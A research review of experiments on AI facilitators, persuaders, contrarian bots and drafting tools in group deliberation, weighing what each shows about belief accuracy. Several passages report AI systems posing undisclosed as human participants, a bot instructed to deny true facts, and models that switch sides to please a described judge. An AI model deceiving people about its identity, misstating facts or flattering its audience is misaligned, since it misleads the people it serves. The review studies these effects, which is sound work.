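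In the town forum, an AI advocate with a clear "AI" badge would satisfy this rule even if it were instructed to deny that the speed limit had reduced injuries. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who used the European Commission's design for their identity label, suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain how they select their audience.

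Operators have little reason to disclose intent voluntarily. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive, and it led participants to see the campaign's methods as less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against the campaign. An organisation with a true message, such as a council that wanted people to know the real injury figures, would face the same effects.

### Willingness to join

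An honest label can also discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each person read six descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions or grouping arguments, and said how interested they would be in taking part. AI did the task in three of the descriptions and humans did it in the other three, assigned at random.

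Respondents were willing to take part in 47.4% of cases when humans did the task and 40.0% when AI did, a relative drop of about 16%. The share of favourable ratings for the expected quality of the discussion also fell, from 56.9% to 47.5%. When asked why, 45% of the 761 people who had firmly rejected at least one AI-run format mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

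These answers concern a hypothetical forum, and experience may change people's minds. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, people who had used an AI facilitator preferred having one. But they had already agreed to take part in a study, whereas a forum has to recruit members who haven't yet tried the AI.

The loss would matter most if the people who stay away know or believe different things from those who join. The reluctance was concentrated among people who see AI as risky. Those who see large benefits in it were about as willing to join an AI-run discussion as a human-run one, or more so. A forum on whether the council should use AI to assess benefit claims could therefore lose many critics of AI, along with whatever they know about such systems' failures.

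Fact-checking was an exception. Respondents rated it about the same whether AI or humans did it, so a forum could probably add an AI fact-checker without deterring many people.

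## Group experiments with a known right answer

In the persuasion experiments, the AI supplied the arguments. But forum members often have the relevant facts between them, and an AI with no information about the subject could still make their beliefs more accurate by getting them to share those facts. Psychologists have a standard test of how well groups share information.

### The hidden-profile task

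In a hidden-profile task, the full set of facts points to one option, but most members' own share of them points to another.

Córdova and colleagues used a version in which three people choose among three candidates for a university post. Each candidate has ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, rated "average", "good" or "exceptional". Participants know that the right candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. The table shows how many each candidate has.

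| Exceptional ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes that everyone sees | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two that only member 1 sees | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two that only member 2 sees | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Two that only member 3 sees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, and so prefers A. By the same count, member 2 prefers B and member 3 prefers C. If member 1 mentions A's exceptional mentorship and teaching, member 3 counts four for A and switches. Member 2 then counts a tie between A and B, and also needs to hear from member 3 that A is exceptional at collaborating. At least two people therefore have to share information before everyone has reason to choose A.

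Groups are bad at combining facts that are split among their members. They tend to discuss facts that everyone already has, and members more readily mention facts that support their own first choice. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people three tasks of this kind. Participants were right 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

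Groups made up entirely of AI agents have the same problem. On a larger set of 65 tasks, they were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The agents could combine facts once someone had stated them, but they rarely tried to find out what facts the others had.

### More facts without better decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested an AI facilitator with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Each group's five members had ten minutes to decide which of three invented cities should host an international sporting event. Each city had ten facts, which were favourable (one point), unfavourable (minus one) or irrelevant (zero). Eldoron was the best city with 6 points, and Myloria was second with 2. But the researchers gave each member only some of the facts, chosen so that Myloria scored highest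 on every member's own list.

Some groups had no help, and others saw an opening message encouraging them to share what they knew. A third set had a sixth participant as facilitator, and a fourth had GPT-4o in that role. The researchers told participants beforehand whether their facilitator was a human or an AI. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities, and both had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

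| Help for the group | Every member contributed a new fact | The facts shared favoured the right city | The group chose the right city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI shared 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unassisted groups, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. One likely reason is that the AI called on individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

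The groups' decisions did not differ significantly between the four arms (p = 0.42). The percentages correspond to 22 of 70 groups being correct without help and 16 of 70 with the AI. Given these counts, the AI could plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as 23 percentage points or raised it by as much as 6, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against a large improvement.

The extra facts seldom changed which city the evidence favoured. The facts pointed to Eldoron in 60% of groups without help and 63% of groups with the AI. The AI also led groups to cover the three cities more evenly, so some of the extra facts presumably supported the wrong cities.

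The bigger loss came afterwards, when most groups that had heard enough to identify the right city still chose another. Facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were much more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members interpreted new facts in light of their first preference.

Participants in all four arms rated their own success at the task highly, although between 69% and 79% of the groups had chosen wrongly.

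### An AI that waits for a reason to speak

Córdova and colleagues' software checked the chat every ten seconds. After each new message, GPT-5 scored its three possible interventions by the criteria in the table, rather than following a fixed timetable.

| Intervention | What raised its score | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Members were discussing several things at once, repeating themselves or asking what they had covered | The discussion was about a single, well-understood issue |
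| Nudge | A member had written nothing in the last eight to ten lines, or had named no specific attributes | Everyone had recently contributed something substantial |
| Devil's advocate | All three agreed quickly and nobody had objected | Members already disagreed, or nobody had made a concrete proposal |

Each score also dropped if the discussion had just begun or if the AI had recently made the same kind of intervention. The instructions described 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so a moderate need was not enough to pass the threshold of 70.

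Suppose that after a dozen messages all three members have written that B looks best, and nobody has asked about teaching. GPT-5 might score a summary at 45, a nudge at 60 and a devil's advocate message at 85. It would then write up to 75 words arguing for another candidate. Before posting a message, the software checked whether anyone had written in the meantime. If so, it discarded the message and GPT-5 scored the updated conversation.

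In one version, the AI posted to the whole group under the name "quori". In another, each member had a facilitator whose messages nobody else saw. The survey afterwards called the AI "the LLM facilitator". The AI didn't have any candidate's ratings, but the group version had a list of which member held which attributes, so it could direct a question about funding to the person who had the answer. The operator of a public forum would rarely have such a list.

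All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without an AI (32.6%). With each version of the AI, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), a significant difference from the groups without one (p = 0.022 for each version).

### More accurate or just more unanimous?

Only unanimous groups could count as correct, so part of the gain may simply come from more groups reaching unanimity. The number of unanimous groups in each arm can be calculated from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report.

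| | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, out of 46 | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Unanimous groups were about equally likely to be right in all three arms. If the unanimous groups with an AI had been right 65% of the time, like those without one, the overall success rate with an AI would still have been 53%. Greater unanimity therefore accounts for about 21 of the 24 percentage points gained. The share of groups that were unanimously wrong also rose, from 17% to 25%, though that could be due to chance.

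About three-quarters of the additional unanimous groups chose the right candidate, compared with about a third if the AI had made split groups settle on a candidate at random. The AI therefore did more than push people to agree on any candidate. But it could have achieved this without informing many people, by turning two-to-one majorities for A into unanimous votes. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for the right candidate, so a lone dissenter had a reason to go along with the others even if they weren't convinced.

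The gain in individual members' accuracy depends on how the split groups voted. If one member of each split group was right, the share of people choosing A was 49% without an AI and 63% with one. If two were right, the shares were 66% and 69%, hardly any improvement.

Evidence about what members knew gives another reason for caution. Córdova and colleagues used the transcripts to work out how many members of each group had seen enough facts by the end to favour A. At least two members had done so in 18 of the 46 groups without an AI and 36 of the 92 with one, which is 39% in both cases. (The group version did better than the private one, with 23 such groups to 13.) But among the groups with at least two such members, 50% chose A unanimously without an AI and 75% did with one.

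Groups in which at most one member had enough facts also chose A more often with an AI (45% compared with 21%). Their members may have learned more than this measure captures, since it doesn't count messages that name no attribute, such as "A has the most exceptionals". Still, the result is better evidence that an AI can help a committee agree on the right choice than that it makes each member better informed.

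### Why the two trials differ

Members' initial favourites probably explain part of the difference in results. In the hiring task, the three members began with three different favourites, one of them correct. In the city task, all five began with the same wrong favourite, so nobody had a reason to argue for Eldoron. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that discussion will help more in the hiring task. The city task needed a devil's advocate, but Alsobay and colleagues' AI had no instructions to act as one.

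The scoring also differed. Alsobay and colleagues asked members what their group had decided and took the majority report as the group's decision. All the reports agreed in 254 of the 281 groups, so an AI that mainly made groups more unanimous could hardly have improved the score.

The hiring task was also easier to finish once the group had all the facts. Its participants knew how to identify the right candidate and only had to count. Participants choosing a city had to judge, for example, whether friendly residents made up for humid weather, and they had more people to persuade. They earned a flat fee whatever they decided, and their AI was an older model.

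Neither trial varied these features one at a time. The gain in the hiring task could also be smaller than it looks, because with 46 groups in each arm the data are compatible with anything from a slight to a very large improvement. A useful next experiment would run the newer facilitator on the city task and have each member privately state a probability for every city before and after the discussion.

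### An AI that adds information

A facilitator without facts can only draw out what members already know. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that looked for information the group was missing. Groups of four or five baseball fans had four and a half minutes to forecast a game being played that evening. In half of the groups, an AI with the display name "(Co)agent Scout" followed the chat, searched the web when it detected a gap, and posted short facts with their sources. It wrote 18% of the messages.

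Excluding ties, groups with the AI picked the winner in 42 of 55 forecasts (76.4%), compared with 33 of 55 (60.0%) for groups without it. Their average error, which also accounted for the winning margin, was 25% lower (p = 0.006). But groups with the AI were right 41% of the time about whether total runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, compared with 45% for groups without it. Schumann and colleagues think the fans knew too little about total runs to use the facts.

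Most of the researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company that makes the AI. The trial covered only 34 games, and several groups forecast each one, so a single surprising result affected many scores. Based on bookmakers' odds, the groups with the AI would be expected to pick about 56% of winners, so luck probably explains some of their 76%. The company's software also inferred each group's forecast from its members' messages instead of counting votes.

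An AI can also add information by disagreeing. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed AIs with ordinary display names in three-member chats without telling the 905 human participants. Some AIs were supportive, and others were contrarian, meaning they questioned assumptions and challenged any emerging consensus. Participants recognised an AI as an AI only 31% of the time.

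One of the study's tasks had a right answer. Participants imagined a plane crash in freezing wilderness and ranked salvaged items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then again after a ten-minute chat. The researchers compared each ranking with one by experts. People who had chatted with one other person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

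Across the whole study, which also included creative and ethical tasks, groups of two people and a contrarian AI scored lower for discourse quality than all-human groups, and their members felt less safe speaking up. A single supportive AI raised discourse quality but did not significantly improve the survival rankings. An operator who chose between the two AIs by discourse quality would therefore have picked the supportive one, which had less evidence of improving accuracy.

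People who talked with two supportive AIs also improved their rankings, by 0.62 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, so something other than contradiction could explain the better rankings. The survival exercise has been in use since at least the 1980s, and the AIs may already have had good answers and passed them on. Yan and colleagues never labelled the AIs, so they could not test whether people would learn as much from a contrarian they knew to be an AI.

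### A bot with the right answer in a small social network

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,265 participants completed three rounds, each with a different checkable statement about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation. In each round, they rated how strongly they believed the statement, read what three others had written about it, rated it again and chose three accounts to follow. For some participants, one of the three others was a bot that had the right answer from the start.

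The bot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its instructions included whether the statement was true. It retrieved news articles, preferring outlets it expected the participant to like, and argued for the right answer in up to four sentences as "an informed citizen". Participants knew they might encounter a bot, but no label showed which account it was. Afterwards, 51% of those who had seen the bot said they had felt they were dealing with bots, compared with 22% of those who had seen only people.

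Proma and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from the truth on a scale of 0 to 4. Between their two ratings, people with a bot moved an average of 0.35 points toward the truth, and people without one moved 0.10. One of the paper's tables swaps the labels for the two groups, but the paper's text has them right. People with a bot moved 0.47 points in rounds when they followed it and 0.21 when they didn't, so their overall average must lie between those figures and can't be 0.10.

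The bot's advantage of 0.25 points is about 6% of the scale. Since the bot always argued for the truth, the experiment shows what a reliably correct participant can do. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot of similar design could spread misinformation. The bot replaced an ordinary participant, who might well have been wrong. A well-informed human or a plain fact-check might have helped just as much.

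The evidence that people also built more accurate networks is weaker. Of those who saw the bot, 70% followed it at least once, and 54% of that group followed it in all three rounds. On average, then, between 49% and 60% followed it per round. Participants chose three of six accounts each time, so picking at random would have given 50%.

Proma and colleagues also report that people with a bot followed more accurate humans. The accounts they followed were on average 1.55 points from the truth, compared with 2.02 for the control group. But before averaging, the researchers removed the most accurate account that each person followed. For someone who followed the bot, this generally removed the bot and left both humans, while in the control group it removed the best human and left the two worse ones.

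This procedure would create a gap even if the bot had no influence on whom people followed. Suppose participants' errors were spread evenly from 0 to 4 and everyone chose accounts at random. Removing the best of three humans would leave an average error of 2.6, while removing the bot would leave two typical humans with an average of 2.0. People followed the bot in about half of the rounds, so the overall gap would be about 0.3 points, roughly two-thirds of the reported gap. A fairer comparison would leave out the bot and average all the humans each person followed.

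## Group experiments with AI opponents, questioners and steelmanning assistants

Trials of AI opponents and questioners in group discussions mostly measure how many arguments people voice, how well they discuss or how satisfied they feel, rather than whether their beliefs become more accurate. None of the group trials below scored members' answers against a known truth. They do show whether an AI changes what a group considers, which matters for accuracy because members can't learn from an argument that nobody raises.

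### A bot that adds missing arguments

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested ArgumentBot, a chatbot that looks for arguments a group has overlooked. They ran two trials in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

Before the trials, the researchers surveyed 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society and turned their answers into a list of arguments for and against. Two, five and eight minutes into each discussion, a language model compared the chat with this list, randomly picked an argument nobody had mentioned, and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation. In the town forum, the bot might ask whether members had considered journey times.

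The bot was always called Alex, but the researchers varied what followed the name. The first trial compared "Alex" and "Alex (Moderator)" with groups that had no bot, and the second added two versions with an AI label. The table shows the second trial's effects in standard deviations, relative to groups without the bot. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Name shown in the chat | Distinct arguments per group | Effect on arguments per person | Effect on the sense of being represented |
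|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alex | 16.2 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 | +0.23* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 | +0.15* | −0.19* |

When the bot acted as a moderator, people voiced a wider range of arguments, whether or not it was labelled as AI. When it acted as a participant, it had no significant effect in this trial, labelled or not, although the unlabelled participant had produced a small increase in the first trial (0.16). The chat highlighted both moderators' messages in orange but not the participants' messages, so the moderator's advantage may come from the highlighting rather than its role.

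The estimated effect of the moderator labelled as AI was about a third smaller than that of the unlabelled one, but the trial was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

Vuk and colleagues excluded the bot's messages when they counted arguments, but they included members' comments that repeated or answered its points. The bot posted three arguments per discussion, and groups with a moderator voiced one or two more arguments than groups without a bot. Members could have produced the whole increase by taking up some of the bot's suggestions, without thinking of anything new. GPT-4o counted the arguments, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 80% of a sample of comments.

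The sense of being represented combines ratings of how well the discussion reflected a person's own views, how freely they could express them, and whether it included marginalised perspectives. This combined rating fell in three of the four arms with a bot, including both arms where the bot was labelled as AI. People in all four arms also felt that opportunities to contribute were less equal, although the bot did not change how evenly members contributed. The researchers suggest that the bot's messages interrupted short conversations, and that a list of mainstream arguments may have left people with unusual views feeling less represented.

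A wider range of arguments improves accuracy only if the added arguments are sound or prompt someone to notice a mistake. ArgumentBot did not check for either, and a count of arguments includes false ones. In one discussion, it presented a disputed claim as fact, writing, "AI can offer more reliable performance in healthcare, unaffected by human limitations". In another, it posted that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms that humans might miss. A member replied "exactly" and added that AI could replace a nurse in detecting problems.

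A bot could choose arguments less randomly by finding which kind of person is missing from the discussion. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues built profiles of typical Dutch citizens from a climate survey of more than 12,000 people. After each round of discussion, their AI identified the profile least represented in the chat and raised objections from that person's point of view, using evidence from a library of documents. They compared it with an AI that looked for common ground. Four groups of four students tried both.

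Most groups became more moderate with the AI that voiced missing views, while two of the four moved further in their original direction with the AI that sought common ground. Four groups are far too few to establish a difference, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Moderation can also make a group less accurate, as when its members correctly lean toward "yes" on whether injuries fell and an AI pulls them back toward the middle.

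### A devil's advocate for a lone dissenter

Sometimes a group doesn't hear an argument because the one person who believes it is afraid to say so. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this situation with 48 Koreans in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors helped decide whether the junior received a bonus. Background instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one, so the groups were choosing between priorities and there was no correct answer.

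Each group decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire, making one decision with an AI and the other without. About every eight messages, GPT-4o identified the majority's view and posted a gentle counterargument, usually as a question. With the AI, juniors' satisfaction rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale for the process and from 4.1 to 5.0 for the outcome. Seniors' satisfaction rose by less. Neither the juniors' sense that they could safely disagree nor anyone's workload changed significantly.

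Juniors said the AI made them feel less alone, but one thought that deciding without it would take less energy if the decision would be the same anyway. A senior found the AI useful at first and then increasingly ignored it.

*Amplifying Minority Voices*, a design paper by Lee, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), proposed letting the dissenter speak through the AI. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. The junior member could send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The AI also posted its own counterarguments, so that the others could not tell which messages came from the junior member. Everyone could see that the account was an AI, but only the junior member knew that it relayed messages.

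| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI posts its own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors felt less safe and less satisfied with the relay than with no AI, although it was meant to protect them. They also wrote more and reported more mental effort and time pressure, though the evidence for these increases is weaker. They had to follow the discussion, compose private messages and wait up to eight turns for the AI to post them. Then they saw the seniors dismiss their ideas, with one senior saying, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

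These results come from only 12 juniors for each version of the AI. The 2026 paper doesn't seem to be an independent replication of the 2025 result. The juniors' safety ratings with the AI's own counterarguments have the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, so the same 12 groups probably appear in each.

The relay also deprived the seniors of evidence by presenting a person's sincere view as routine AI dissent. A colleague who disagrees despite the risk gives the others much more reason to think again than an AI that objects to whatever the majority says, and some seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearly attributing relayed messages to a human, even an anonymous one, might give them more weight.

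About 80% of the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference, with or without an AI. The AI's own counterarguments made juniors happier with the decisions, though most still went against them. The Korean experiments could not have detected a gain in accuracy because these decisions had no right answer, unlike the hidden-profile task in which Córdova and colleagues tried a devil's advocate.

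### Questions before the discussion

An AI can also prepare people for a discussion and then stay out of it. Li and colleagues tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, and ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

Everyone read a short factual briefing. Some participants then spent seven minutes talking with a chatbot they knew was an AI, while others spent the time writing about their views. The same three questions guided both activities: what is your main reason, what do you know and what are you merely assuming, and how might someone who disagrees argue? A control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed the policy for ten minutes without AI.

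The chatbot was instructed to remain neutral and reply in two or three sentences. It could ask people to explain step by step how a policy would work, but not raise one objection after another, because that might make them defensive. When someone asked for a fact, it suggested a search they could do themselves.

Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher for discourse quality than the control groups (d = 0.31) and the groups that had reflected in writing without it (d = 0.27). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and both effects are small to moderate. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median control group. Written reflection without the chatbot brought no detectable improvement.

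Google's Gemma 4, the same model that ran the chatbot, also scored the quality of the discussions. It rated each relevant message on seven criteria, such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. If Gemma's scoring is biased towards the kind of reasoning it encourages as a chatbot, the people it coached might get higher marks. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of a second Google model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and report good agreement. A better safeguard would be for people to score all the discussions without knowing which groups used the chatbot.

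The improvement appeared in the 303 groups whose members initially disagreed (d = 0.38 against the control groups) but not in the 88 whose members initially agreed. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason best when someone disagrees with them. But 88 groups split among three conditions is a small sample, and roughly three-quarters of those 88 discussed public broadcasting, so the topic may explain why they didn't improve.

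A higher score for discourse quality doesn't imply greater accuracy, as Yan and colleagues found with their contrarian AI. Before the discussion, 30% of the people who used Li and colleagues' chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of the control group. By the end of the discussion, however, opinions in all three groups had moved about equally far and in the same directions.

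The result closest to a measure of calibration favours writing alone. People who wrote alone rated their own understanding of the policy lower than the other two groups did. These lower ratings may have been more realistic, since earlier research has found that people overestimate how well they understand policies until they try to explain them. The chatbot produced no such drop, even though it also asked people to separate what they knew from what they assumed. But writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme opinions than watching the video did.

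A short quiz could have tested whether either exercise improved accuracy. The briefings contained checkable facts, such as that federal grants provided about 11% of public television's revenue in 2024. Participants could have answered questions about these facts and rated their confidence before and after reflecting, and the policies themselves would have remained open to debate.

### Helping people state views they reject

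Participants in Li and colleagues' study said they understood the other side's reasons better after talking with the chatbot. The difference was small (d of about 0.17) and no longer significant after the discussion. People can also be wrong about how well they understand their opponents. A harder and more informative test is whether they can state an opposing view so well that the people who hold it accept the description.

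Few experiments test whether AI helps people do this. *How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) is one of the closest. Its system showed each of 63 people five posts about whether hunting should be allowed, taken unchanged from a debate website. After each post, it asked five questions that had participants restate the view, then consider its reasons and assumptions, and then compare it with their own. Finally, participants had to recall one of the five posts and mark whether it was for, against or neutral on each of five concepts, such as hunters and outdoor activity.

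Participants got 44% right with one method of selecting posts and 49% with another, compared with 33% for random guessing. This is a poor result for people who had just written five answers about the post, since someone who remembered only that it was in favour of hunting could probably have beaten chance.

People made the most mistakes on concepts where either they or the post took no position, not on those where the two disagreed. A steelmanning assistant might therefore help by pointing out what an opponent has not claimed. In the town forum, for instance, it could remind supporters of the speed limit that someone who doubts the fall in injuries may not object to slower driving.

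The experiment was not a proper test of steelmanning. The system chose the posts but did not strengthen their arguments, and no comparison group read the posts without the questions. Tarvirdians and colleagues also checked people's answers against labels attached to the text, but did not ask any supporters or opponents of hunting whether the answers were fair to them.

An "ideological Turing test", in which people argue for a view they reject and try to pass as someone who holds it, would come closer. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) randomly assigned people to argue for their own position or the opposing one. Participants debated others in some sessions and wrote alone in others. Researchers could adapt the method by having half of the writers first talk with a steelmanning assistant and the other half read an ordinary article on the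 opposing case. Supporters of that case would then judge the arguments without knowing who wrote them.

Passing would show that people have accurate beliefs about what their opponents think, but not that they are closer to the truth about the issue.

### Can one model argue every side?

Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them. An AI assistant can argue for almost any position, but if a forum uses one model for every side, the model has to argue each side about equally well.

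Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, and each argued both for and against its own leaning. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged which model won each debate.

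All four models won more often when they argued for the answer they leaned toward. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without being told which side the model favoured, it tended to prefer those that went against the model's leaning. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI. The winning pattern may have a simpler explanation. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, so it evidently had leanings of its own. If these often matched the debaters' leanings, as they might in models trained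 on similar text, the favoured side would win more often even if its arguments were no better.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the models argue less well for positions they don't favour. No human judged the debates, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. The questions have no agreed answers, so the results don't measure accuracy. On factual questions, if a model argued more persuasively for its own view, the case for the other side would look weaker than it is, even when the other side is right.

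When the models took turns in these debates, the judge favoured whichever spoke second in nearly every pairing. An operator can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time. When the models could choose which side to defend, they often dropped their own view if the researchers described a judge who would disagree with it, but rarely without such a description. An AI that picks its side after reading the forum may therefore tell members what they already think, so the operator should assign the sides.

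Models don't always play the roles they are assigned. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 argued against the conspiracy theories it was instructed to promote. This can happen with ordinary roles too. Musi and colleagues gave three models the same instruction to play four critical characters. In the sample dialogues, ChatGPT and Claude used all four, but Llama 3.1 used only the questioner and the rebutter, leaving out the character who was supposed to offer alternatives.

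## Experiments with AI that drafts statements a group can agree on

An AI drafter uses what members have written to propose a group statement that they might all endorse, without taking a side. Researchers have mostly tested such drafters on political questions without agreed answers, so they have measured endorsement and agreement, not belief accuracy. The best-known drafter is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas.

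### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had groups of about five British adults consider three questions in an hour. For each question, the procedure went as follows:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate group statements.
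3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects statements to show the group. Members then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements. Members rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

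Everyone knew that an algorithm generated the statements, which amounts to disclosing the AI's identity, but the researchers did not test what difference this knowledge made. Group members never spoke or wrote to one another, and Tessler and colleagues compare the machine to a mediator who meets each party separately.

Suppose that three members of the town forum use it to discuss the speed limit. Asha has seen the police records, knows that injuries fell and wants to keep the limit. Ben thinks the roads are no safer and wants to scrap it. Carla also doubts that injuries fell, but she would give the limit more time. The second model predicts these rankings:

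| Candidate statement | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Injuries have fallen, so the limit should stay." | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B: "Injuries have not fallen, but the limit deserves another year." | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| C: "Injuries have not fallen, so the limit should go." | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |

Each candidate is one person's first choice, so counting first choices would produce a tie. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the Schulze method as an example of a suitable rule. This method compares candidates two at a time. Ben and Carla prefer B to A, and Asha and Carla prefer B to C, so B wins. If the model had also written a near copy of B, the copy would beat A and C as well, so similar statements can't split the vote. Rankings also limit what members can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. A 2022 prototype averaged predicted levels of agreement instead.

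The winning statement is wrong about the injuries. Asha can point this out in her critique and cite the police figures, but Ben and Carla will learn of those figures only if the machine includes them in a revised statement. The machine selects statements by predicted approval and doesn't check facts. The revision might read, "Some of us believe that injuries have fallen and others doubt it, but we all want another year's trial and published figures." All three could sign that even though only Asha was right about the injuries.

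### What the trials found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. The table shows the main comparisons. The agreement index is the percentage of a group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60.

| Comparison | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's statement or a human mediator's | 439 | People preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
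| Revised statement or initial statement | 1,692 | People preferred the revised one 64 to 68% of the time |
| Revision that used the critiques or one that ignored them | 245 | People ranked the one that used them higher |
| Agreement index before and after using the machine | 1,692 | Rose by 6 to 9 points |
| Agreement index before and after rating one another's opinions | 372 | No detectable change |

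The human mediators were participants, not professionals. The researchers picked one at random from each group of six, trained them, and promised a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105. People still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length, but length may explain part of the 56%.

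The comparison with human mediators left out the critiques, which turned out to matter. The 245-person experiment ruled out the possibility that people preferred revised statements simply because they had put more effort into them. Everyone in that experiment wrote critiques, but only some of the statements used them.

Groups became less divided after using the machine. In one set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Reading and rating one another's opinions had no such effect, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain the change. But people in that comparison couldn't reply to one another either, so the trial doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that a good shared text matters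 more than having an AI write it.

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements neglected minority opinions. They used software that turns text into lists of numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the first draft leaned toward the majority and drew objections from the minority. This measure captures a statement's overall position, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. Outside raters who compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators saw no difference in how well the two included minority views.

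Weighting each view by the share of members who hold it is a sensible standard for values, but not for facts. If the one member in five who disagrees has read the police records, a statement that gives her view a weight of 0.2, or even 0.36, still misinforms the other four.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

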